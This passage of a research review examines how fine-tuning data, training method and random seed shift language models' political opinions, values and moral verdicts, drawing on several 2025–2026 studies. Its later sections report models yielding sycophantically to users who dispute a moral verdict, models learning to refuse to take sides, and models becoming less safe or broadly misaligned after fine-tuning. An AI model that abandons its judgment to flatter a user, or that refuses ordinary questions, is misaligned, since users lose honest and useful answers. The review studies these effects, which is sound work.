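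This is good evidence against a large role for chance, but it comes from changing the schedule, not the seed. The data also had an obvious connection to harm, like the medical advice that misaligned every model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, and insecure code might give a different result. Since the comparison uses average scores, two runs could still have misbehaved on different questions.

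Some questions produced much worse answers than others after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which ones from the network's internal activity before fine-tuning. Their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores, so the starting model accounts for some of the pattern. The rest could come from the fine-tuning data, the seed or noise in the scoring.

### Training a model to argue about morals

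In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained models on moral dilemmas and tested them on others to find out whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each, from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and reinforcement learning made the winning kinds of argument more likely. The experiment has three training runs, so it is easy to mistake for a seed study.

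The three runs used different designs. In the main run, training updated the model using only its final answers, not the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Another run also used the reasoning, and the last replaced the dilemmas from novels with synthetic ones. The researchers trained each design once. The table shows the results on new moral questions:

| Result | Before training | Main run | Reasoning also trained | Synthetic dilemmas |
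|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 47.7% | 48.6% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 11.8% |

All three runs roughly halved the share of verdicts that flipped, which suggests that the improvement does not depend on a lucky seed. The standard deviation of the three figures is only 0.5 points, but with so few runs the true standard deviation could be about 3 points, by the same calculation as for the Greek reasoning scores. Runs with similar flip rates may also give different verdicts. For example, one run could consistently favour telling the truth in a dilemma where another consistently favours keeping a promise.

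The two alternative runs sided with the storyteller 3.7 and 4.6 points more often than the main run, but these differences are harder to interpret. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, but they account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. If the main run happened to have a favourable seed, both alternatives would look worse by comparison.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues guard against this by attributing an effect to a design feature only if one alternative differs from the main run and the other does not. This rule helps if the main run is unusual, but not if one of the alternatives is. For example, the model's accuracy at identifying fables' morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4% in the main run, but was 2.1 points higher than that in the run that also trained the reasoning. Training the reasoning may have prevented some of the loss, or the difference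 might have disappeared with another seed.

### Predicting answers to survey questions

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the main results of *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* separately for each of three seeds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict a survey respondent's answer from a description of that person, including age, religion and party. They used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with Americans' answers. The results cover 174 questions from the training data, put to different respondents, and 65 new questions from a later survey.

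The researchers compared three training methods. One taught the model the frequencies of different answers in each demographic group. Another used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions about individuals, and the last combined that reward with one for matching the group frequencies. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each seed:

| Method | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
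|---|---|---|
| Group frequencies | 47.12, 47.23, 47.13 | 46.20, 45.66, 45.78 |
| Individual predictions | 52.16, 50.23, 52.30 | 53.15, 53.46, 53.90 |
| Combined rewards | 52.27, 51.86, 53.05 | 53.12, 52.80, 53.32 |

With the first method, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.06 points on familiar questions to 0.28 on unfamiliar ones, as we might expect from underspecification. But it fell from 1.16 to 0.38 with the second method and from 0.61 to 0.26 with the third. Three runs are too few to establish any of these changes, but they do not show that seeds always matter more on unfamiliar questions.

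Besides accuracy on individuals, Ma and colleagues measured the divergence between the predicted and the real frequencies of answers. For all three methods, this divergence varied more between seeds on unfamiliar questions. For the method that learned group frequencies, the standard deviation rose from 0.0001 to 0.0008, though its average divergence was only 0.031. Some of the increase could be noise, because the unfamiliar test had fewer than half as many responses to predict.

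The seed affected the first method most on a measure of whether it had learned how groups differ. This measure is the correlation between each group's predicted and actual differences from the overall answers. On unfamiliar questions, the correlations were 0.080, 0.060 and 0.045, so the model had learned little about group differences with any seed. The combined method's correlations were between 0.320 and 0.332.

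These experiments probably understate how much the results would vary if the whole procedure were repeated. The two methods that used reinforcement learning started from the same preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning, which Ma and colleagues did not repeat. The models were also predicting people's answers rather than giving their own. A model can correctly predict that a Republican and a Democrat will answer a question differently without taking either side, so its predictions could stay stable even if its own answers changed a lot.

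### Moral verdicts for each seed

The search found no experiments that repeat fine-tuning with different seeds and report each resulting model's moral verdicts. Researchers have measured how much the seed changes a model's agreement with political parties and its susceptibility to cognitive biases, but neither is a moral judgment. An unpublished or obscure study of moral verdicts may exist.

Comparing released models gives only a rough indication of how much the seed matters. *Moral foundations theory* divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies differ systematically in how much importance they give these categories when judging dilemmas. If these differences came mostly from the seed, models from one company should resemble each other no more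 than they resemble a competitor's. The differences between companies therefore suggest that a company's data and methods matter more than chance, at least for average scores. But models from one company may also be alike because they share a base model or training data generated by an earlier model. The study could not determine which stage of training produced the differences.

Average scores like these could also hide many reversals on individual dilemmas. The closest measurement of such reversals comes from the toxicity classifiers, where two runs disagreed on about 7% to 8% of texts. Those classifiers had thousands of labelled examples of the exact judgment they were tested on. An assistant's fine-tuning data may contain few examples that resemble the nurse's dilemma, which could make reruns disagree more often. But all the reruns would start from the same base model, and if it already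 leaned strongly towards one answer, most would probably keep it.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can measure how strong that lean is before any retraining. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts less often than DeepSeek when asked about the same scenarios again, so a small change in its weights should also reverse fewer of its verdicts. Retraining a model with several seeds would test this by showing whether the verdicts that change are mostly those on which the original model was inconsistent.

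## Changing the share of opinions in post-training data

The effect of a seed is easier to judge when compared with the effect of deliberately changing the training data. Liu and colleagues measured both by training models on eleven mixtures of two groups' survey answers and repeating part of the experiment with new seeds. The models gave opinions on political and social questions rather than moral verdicts.

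### Eleven corpora from the same questions

The questions come from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew surveys that Ma and colleagues also used. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, such as "very harmful" and "somewhat helpful". This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They treated a group's most common answer as its opinion, although on many of the party questions Democrats and Republicans chose the options in similar proportions.

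Training used 25 rewordings of each of half the questions in each comparison and left out the other half. This gave 2,500 training examples for the party comparison.

The mixture p is the share of training examples that carry the first group's answer, which for party means the Democratic one. The eleven corpora for each comparison run from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of 0.1 and differ only in the answers. The mixture enters each training method differently:

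- **SFT:** the model learns to give the Democratic answer on a share p of the examples and the Republican answer on the rest.
- **DPO:** every example pairs the two answers, and the Democratic one is the preferred answer in a share p of the pairs.
- **GRPO:** each time a question comes up, the software picks one party's answer as the target, choosing the Democratic one with probability p. It then rewards whichever of the model's eight attempts match the target.

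The researchers used LoRA to apply these methods to three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B). They compared five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus. To score a model, they took the option number it gave the highest probability, which avoids sampling noise.

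If a model gives the Democratic answer to D questions and the Republican answer to R questions, its agreement score is

agreement = D / (D + R)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each party equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model overshoots its corpus:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

For example, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on a corpus with 60% Democratic answers, so its amplification was 0.12. The experiment has no scores from before training because the base models chose the first option, whatever it was, on at least about 95% of the questions.

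### How a small majority grows

The table gives the average amplification over the three models and three comparisons, leaving out the balanced and the completely one-sided corpora. The highest possible average is 0.25.

| Training path | Questions in the corpus | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 |
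| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 |

On questions that the corpus covered, the models exaggerated the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. On new questions, agreement still rose with the mixture, mainly between 30% and 70%, but levelled off outside that range. The models' average distance from an even split was 0.35 on covered questions and 0.17 on new ones, compared with the 0.27 expected if agreement had matched the mixture exactly.

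Some amplification is to be expected after SFT because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable answer. A model that has learned a 60:40 split perfectly gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60%, but this method counts it as answering Democratic every time. They therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification shrank on every path, most after SFT, but it did not disappear.

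DPO also pushes the probabilities towards the majority. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains that training that maximizes a reward can turn a slight majority in the preference data into a strong preference in the model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60:40 preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Liu and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0.1 for DPO. At that setting, ideal training would multiply the odds of the Democratic answer by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so a model that starts at 50% would end at 98%. Actual training stops well short of this.

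### The last method and the effect of reasoning

Amplification depended more on the training path than on the choice of model or groups. Running DPO after GRPO produced more amplification than the reverse order in eight of the nine combinations of model and comparison, though this may be due more to the final method itself than to the order.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from after DPO because the model is already confident. A confident model gives the same answer in all eight attempts, so every attempt gets the same reward. They measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. After training on balanced corpora, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.7 with SFT then DPO, and above 0.9 when GRPO came after DPO.

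If this explanation is right, the weak amplification on that path is partly a failure to learn. Llama needed a corpus with 80% Democratic answers to reach an agreement score of 0.74 when GRPO came last, but it reached 0.77 with only 60% when DPO came last.

Reasoning before answering removed most of the exaggeration. In this version of the experiment, another language model wrote a justification for each answer in the SFT and DPO data, and the trained models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Agreement then stayed close to the mixture on questions the data covered and varied less with the mixture on new ones.

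The models were almost certain of each answer after reasoning, and the overall mixture of opinions does not determine which questions get the Democratic answer. The random seed or small differences in the examples could decide that, even in a model that looks faithful to a 60% Democratic corpus because it gives the Democratic answer to 60 questions out of 100.

### Twenty points of mixture against a new seed

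For the party questions, Liu and colleagues repeated all five paths with two more seeds, which gave three runs for every model and mixture. The seed controlled the order of the examples, the starting values of the LoRA weights and the answers sampled during GRPO. They calculated the standard deviation of agreement across the three runs at each mixture, then took the root mean square of the eleven results. This average, which gives large values more weight, ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 depending on the model and the path.

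For Llama after SFT alone, the variation between seeds was 0.042. Raising the Democratic share from 40% to 60% moved its agreement from 0.26 to 0.72, a change about 11 times as large. In this middle range, a new seed typically shifted Llama's agreement about as much as changing the mixture by 2 percentage points would.

The ratio was similar or higher on three other paths:

| Path for Llama | Agreement at 40% | Agreement at 60% | Seed standard deviation | Ratio |
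|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.042 | 11 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.023 | 22 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 18 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.056 | 9 |

These ratios somewhat overstate the effect of the mixture relative to that of the seed. Without the balanced and one-sided corpora, the seed figure for SFT rises to 0.047 and the ratio falls to 10. The difference between two separately trained models also includes chance variation from both, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2, to about 0.06. The effect of the mixture would still be nearly eight times as large, so the conclusion holds for this change of mixture.

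When effects are smaller, someone comparing them could still mistake variation between seeds for a real difference. OLMo's average amplification on the party questions was 0.081 when DPO came last and 0.040 when GRPO came last, but with DPO last, its amplification at a given mixture typically varied by 0.087 between seeds. Averaging over eight mixtures should remove some of that noise, though perhaps not much, because the runs at different mixtures shared a seed. For Llama, the averages were 0.173 and 0.002, and the typical variation between seeds was only 0.020 and 0.024, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

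GRPO after SFT was among the most variable paths for Qwen and OLMo, at 0.064 for both, but not for Llama. The researchers suggest this may be because GRPO samples answers randomly. SFT followed by DPO varied less than SFT alone on all three models.

The seed figures here are consistent with many individual answers flipping between reruns, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If every rerun decided each of the 100 covered questions independently, with a 26% chance of choosing the Democratic answer, the standard deviation of agreement would be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 100) = 0.044, close to what Liu and colleagues found. Yet two such reruns would disagree on about 38% of the questions. The real reruns used the same training examples and probably agreed much more than that, but the standard deviations alone cannot confirm it.

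### Individual answers to new questions

The seed check covered only questions in the corpus, but underspecification implies that reruns will differ most on questions outside it. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this by counting differing answers to questions that the models had not trained on.

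Törnberg and colleagues tested whether AI systems would diverge politically if each learned from its own users. They trained two copies of the same model with DPO on simulated feedback to OpinionQA questions. One copy's simulated users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, without randomly sampling the answers. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three models.

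On average, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all fifteen runs, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average. But not every answer moved in the expected direction, so the average political gap understates how much the copies differed.

Some of those differences could be due to chance. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one copy on each mixture in the main experiment, so the consistent political direction is better evidence of the mixture's effect than the percentages are.

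A smaller experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model offers a rough control. Two copies of the model differed on 31.9% of new questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when they learned from different random samples of the general population's opinions. The mixture of opinions therefore affected individual answers about eight times as much as this kind of chance did, which is similar to Liu and colleagues' result for averages. But the researchers ran each condition only once and report a single seed for the whole comparison, so the 3.8% may leave out the effects of data order and starting weights.

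The intensity of training also mattered a great deal. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, opposite audiences produced different answers on only 3.1% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8% for Mistral. If training is light enough, changing the mixture can have an effect no larger than the differences that arise by chance in the small model.

### Opinions or option numbers

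It is less clear that Liu and colleagues' models learned opinions. The researchers tested the trained models with four alternative prompts. Two reworded the request, for example by asking which statement was closer to the model's "own view", and gave broadly similar results. Replacing the option numbers with letters weakened the mixture's effect slightly after SFT and much more on other training paths.

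Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect, so that a model trained on more Democratic answers gave more Republican ones. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to choose particular option numbers, which now belonged to different answers. This does not invalidate the comparison between mixture and seed, since both figures came from the same prompt, but it makes "more Democratic" a doubtful description of what changed. The researchers also gave the five prompts to the ordinary assistant versions of the three models, which were not trained on these corpora, and reversing the options again changed more answers than any other variation.

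Dierking and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side at a time and kept all questions about work and family for testing. After SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family. They also increasingly took that side when they answered in their own words, which suggests that training on multiple-choice answers can change more than which option numbers a model tends to choose.

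This transfer was much stronger than what Liu and colleagues found, probably because a single principle accounted for all the right answers in each of Dierking and colleagues' corpora. The opinions of Democrats, or of people without a college education, do not follow from one principle. But Dierking and colleagues' corpora were completely one-sided apart from some deliberately mislabelled examples, and the researchers trained each model only once for each combination of value, side and setting. The results are good evidence that a preference can spread to new topics, but they provide little evidence about how much the seed matters.

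One-sided training also made the models worse at following an explicit instruction to adopt the opposite value. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which action matched that value when asked directly.

### Removing a preference with later training

Liu and colleagues tested whether a balanced dataset removes a political leaning that a model has already picked up. They used SFT to create eleven Llama models, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each one further on each of the eleven mixtures.

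A second round of SFT brought all eleven models back to an even split when the new corpus was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced corpus changed the models' leanings only slightly. The DPO data had to be between 60% and 70% Republican to reverse the most Democratic model's leaning.

The formula for reward-based training explains this difference. A balanced corpus gives both answers the same score, so the formula multiplies their probabilities under the starting model by the same exponential factor. The ideal result of DPO is therefore the starting model, with its leaning unchanged. SFT's objective does not keep the model close to the starting model in this way.

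GRPO sometimes failed completely to change a model's leaning. The most Republican model stayed Republican even when the new corpus was 100% Democratic, presumably because it never produced a Democratic answer for the algorithm to reward. Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO preserved the original leaning most strongly, but the middle stage in those runs had also used the original mixture, so the models had an extra stage of training on it.

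Models with an even split after retraining can still respond very differently to pressure, depending on their earlier training. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to ignore the question and choose the answer of the group the model agreed with less. Among models with an even split after two stages of training, those that were also balanced after the first stage changed 58% of the relevant answers, compared with 7% for those that started out Republican and 5% for those that started out Democratic. Each of these sets contained only two to four models, but the pattern was similar after three stages. D'Amour and colleagues would predict similar differences between models with equal agreement scores, though here the cause was the training history and not the seed.

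### From opinion surveys to ordinary training data

Real post-training datasets consist mostly of material other than opinions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the data used to train Olmo 3. They found a clear left or right leaning in 2.6% of the supervised fine-tuning documents and 2.3% of the DPO documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in the fine-tuning data and more than four to one in the DPO data.

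Liu and colleagues diluted their party corpus with exam questions. Amplification after SFT fell slightly when they added as many exam questions as opinions, but adding up to five times as many produced no consistent further drop. Even at the highest dilution, opinions made up a sixth of the data, several times the share of political documents in the Olmo 3 samples. The opinions also directly answered the test questions, whereas a left-leaning article in a training set might not answer any survey question. Bhatia and colleagues studied the more realistic case of values shifting during post-training on existing datasets.

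Models can also pick up a preference from training data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with a political, educational or religious slant answer ordinary exam questions, sentence puzzles and maths problems, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up a little of the slant. On questions from the original corpus, the agreement scores of smaller models with opposite teachers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the smaller model, while the teachers' scores differed by about 63 points. Any one of these small gaps could be mistaken for a seed effect, but chance is unlikely to have produced gaps in the same direction for every type of task, teacher and smaller model.

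Evidence from political opinions applies even less directly to moral verdicts, partly because political opinions mix values with other things. Surveys also supply a known answer from each group, which a developer can add to the corpus in a chosen proportion, and most dilemmas lack such answers. An ordinary corpus may contain no answers to the nurse's dilemma, in which case training would have no majority to exaggerate. The model would have to extend what it had learned from other cases, as Liu and colleagues' models did on new questions. The mixture had less influence on those questions, and the researchers did not measure the seed's influence.

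## Swapping ordinary datasets and following released models through training

Liu and colleagues built their corpora to teach opinions. Developers usually choose post-training data for other reasons, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, but this ordinary data can also change a model's stances. Researchers have measured this by fine-tuning one base model on different public datasets, and by testing the checkpoints that developers release after each stage of training. Most of these comparisons use a single training run per dataset or stage, so chance could explain part of any difference.

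### One base model after WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, popular datasets that weren't built to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that another OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

The test questions came from a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues removed the purely factual ones and kept 550, with 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o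 on 92%.

Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers about immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

"Neutral" includes answers that avoid the question. The researchers looked more closely at 500 neutral examples from WildChat and classified 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussions. The model had therefore partly learned from GPT-3.5 to decline to take sides. Such a model might refuse to advise the nurse, which is different from judging her dilemma to be evenly balanced.

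Longer training on WildChat cannot explain the difference. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca, so its training run lasted about 6,000 updates compared with 1,100. But the neutral share came close to its peak after 9% of the WildChat run, or roughly 540 updates, about half the length of the Alpaca run.

Bhatia and colleagues report no reruns with other seeds, but the experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much results could vary by chance. Its agreement scores had a typical standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.076, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the difference between two single runs. The gap between the WildChat and Alpaca models is 0.37, more than three times as large, though the share of neutral answers is a different measure and might vary more. WildChat also led to more neutral answers across the other models and topics,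 and chance alone would not produce such a consistent pattern. Chance is much harder to rule out for the 0.15 rise in support after Alpaca, considering that model and topic alone.

### Why common preference data change little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but does not compare the model with its starting point, and it changes the model little once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

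The researchers conclude that these datasets caused little or no change in values. That fits many results, such as the shifts on abortion after training on UltraFeedback, none of which exceeded 0.13. It fits others less well, since SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 on the same dataset, which is larger than some of the changes from supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance. Suppose both answers to a question about immigration describe the arguments on each side, and the raters preferred the clearer one. Training on this pair teaches the model to write more clearly but doesn't push it to become more or less favourable to immigration. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far apart the stances of the two answers were in each pair, which they call the value gap, and found it was very small in most pairs of both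 datasets.

To test the explanation, they widened the gap on purpose. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as better and another set with the labels reversed. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama that had first trained on WildChat:

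| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO turned a mostly neutral model into one that strongly supported or strongly opposed abortion, depending only on which answer in each pair was labeled "better". A new seed is very unlikely to produce changes of 0.84 and 0.90 in opposite directions. The changes after PPO were small, and without reruns a shift of 0.08 could easily be noise.

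Bhatia and colleagues suggest that DPO strengthens stances a model already takes and only partly reverses others. The abortion results do not fit this well, because opposition became the dominant stance after rising by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or less. The starting model did matter in other cases. Training on data that favoured opposition to immigration raised opposition by 0.46 in Llama, but the same data raised it by only 0.16 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

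A difference in learning rates also weakens the comparison between methods. The rate was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO, so DPO could move the weights much further at each step. Törnberg and colleagues found that lighter training removed most of the effect of opposite audiences, and it may also have reduced the effects of PPO and SimPO here. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. They found larger shifts when they weakened the penalty, so it probably accounts for part of the difference.

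### How Olmo 3's values changed at each stage

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels examined the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, a model that people actually use. They gave its released checkpoints 43,960 requests from the value-conflict test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, with the test's thousands of values merged into 265. For each request, the value that the answer favoured more strongly counted as the winner. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these results to score the values and rank them for each checkpoint.

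A value ranking predicts some models' choices much better than others'. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026) reports that rankings predicted 88.1% of new comparisons for xAI's Grok-4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. Two models like o4-mini could therefore have similar rankings and still resolve many individual conflicts differently.

Olmo's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data and then on instruction data, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The rankings changed most during the instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during the reasoning stage, and least during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably had little effect because it rewarded only answers that software can check.

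The two large shifts went in opposite directions. Instruction fine-tuning, whose data included examples about handling harmful requests, raised values such as sensitivity to trauma in the ranking. DPO moved many safety-related values back down and raised values such as goal orientation and luxury. This seems to contradict Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference data change little, although Olmo's developers used different preference data and the ranking covers compliance with harmful requests as well as stances on public controversies.

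Most of the change during DPO came from models refusing less often. In this test, the answers that most strongly express a value are sometimes refusals. For example, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining a request to copy something. When a model refuses less, intellectual property falls in the ranking along with every other value linked to refusal in the test, so a shift in dozens of values can reflect a single change in behaviour. Sun and colleagues built a second version of the test with requests that rarely lead to refusals, but the changes still partly followed the same division between cautious and less cautious values.

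Direct tests with harmful requests support this account. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks. Olmo 3's Think version is a separate branch that reasons at length before answering.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
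| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The fall of about 30 points or more after instruction fine-tuning is too large to attribute to the seed. The later rise from 4.8% to 9.8% could be due to the seed, because Fraser and colleagues found gaps of up to nine points between seeds after fine-tuning on harmless data. Testing the same checkpoint on more benchmarks would not settle this, since every test would reflect the same DPO run. Latif and colleagues found a rise after DPO in both the Instruct and the Think branch, which is more informative because the branches had separate DPO runs.

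The same study also compares five versions of Olmo trained on different data. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to produce each one. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, 20.2% for a mixture, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general requests. The 45-point range is much wider than any seed effect measured on refusals so far, but the 5.5-point gap between code and the mixture is not. The rewards also differed between versions, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the prompts.

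### Predicting a shift from the data alone

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models on narrower datasets, and the models' values changed every time. Three copies of Llama, each trained on harmful advice about a different topic (finance, medicine or sport), ended up with similar value rankings. The three would probably not have shifted the same way if most of the change were due to chance. Training Olmo on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, even though the code had no obvious connection to those values.

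It can be hard to guess the direction of a change by reading the data. In one experiment, the researchers applied DPO to Olmo's fine-tuned checkpoint using pairs in which the preferred answer was the less harmful one. The model became less safe because it learned to imitate the preferred answers, which were still more harmful than what it would have written itself.

To predict such changes without training, Sun and colleagues fed both answers from each preference pair into the model and recorded its internal activity. They subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from that for the preferred one, averaged the differences across the dataset, and compared this average with the pattern of activity associated with each value. They predicted that a value would rise more in the ranking the more closely its pattern matched the average.

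The predictions for Olmo's DPO stage had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. This is indirect evidence about chance, because the prediction uses the data and the starting model but not the seed. It can succeed only to the extent that those two determine the result. Its errors could come from the seed, noise in the value test or the simplicity of the method. Sun and colleagues caution that the method probably detects the general change in refusal rather than 265 separate changes. It may predict very little for a dilemma like the nurse's, where refusing is not the main issue.

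Swapping the labels gave further evidence that the data matter. The researchers trained Olmo's fine-tuned checkpoint on about 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped labels raised values associated with refusal and produced a larger, more regular change than the original labels. The model was evidently easier to push further towards caution than away from it. The researchers didn't rerun either experiment, so the difference in size between the two changes is less certain than their direction.

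### Political stances in training corpora and models

Ceron and colleagues looked for a link between data and stance in finished models, without training any of their own. They compared Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia with samples of the data behind each one. For eight broad policies, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration, they counted the documents that supported the policy (S) and those that opposed it (O), then calculated the corpus's stance as

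stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents, for example, the stance is 0.2. The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave the models 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version, which removes much of the noise from wording and sampling.

Across the eight policies, the correlation between a corpus's stances and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88. It was above 0.9 for the base Olmo model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Pythia had the lowest correlation, 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

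These correlations don't establish that the data determine the stances, because the corpora are too similar to one another. The stances of the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Each correlation also rests on only eight policies. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results show an association and not that changing the data would change the model.

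The three models come from separate training runs on largely separate data, yet Olmo and Falcon2 leaned the same way on most of the policies. Pythia differed mainly in slightly favouring restrictions on migration. This much agreement would be surprising if a new seed often reversed a model's average position on a broad policy. The study did not compare the models' answers to individual statements, so it cannot show how often those answers differed.

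Olmo's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later checkpoints, as we would expect if pretraining matters more than post-training. This seems to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' results, partly because the two studies measured different things. WildChat mostly changed whether a model took a side on immigration, while Ceron and colleagues measured which side a model favoured when it gave a usable answer.

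### Moral verdicts from models with the same base

Two studies of released models do test moral verdicts. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined when models abandon a verdict because a user disagrees. The researchers used 240 short first-person accounts, including one from somebody who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user express the opposite opinion, challenge the answer or make a neutral remark. They measured how likely the model was to change the verdict at each of 741 checkpoints from 30 models' training histories.

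Post-training changed the average amount of yielding only moderately. The extra probability of abandoning a verdict when the user disagreed typically rose or fell by 0.11 between the base model and the finished assistant. The cases on which models yielded changed much more. For example, Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters. In the peanut case, the user's disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant.

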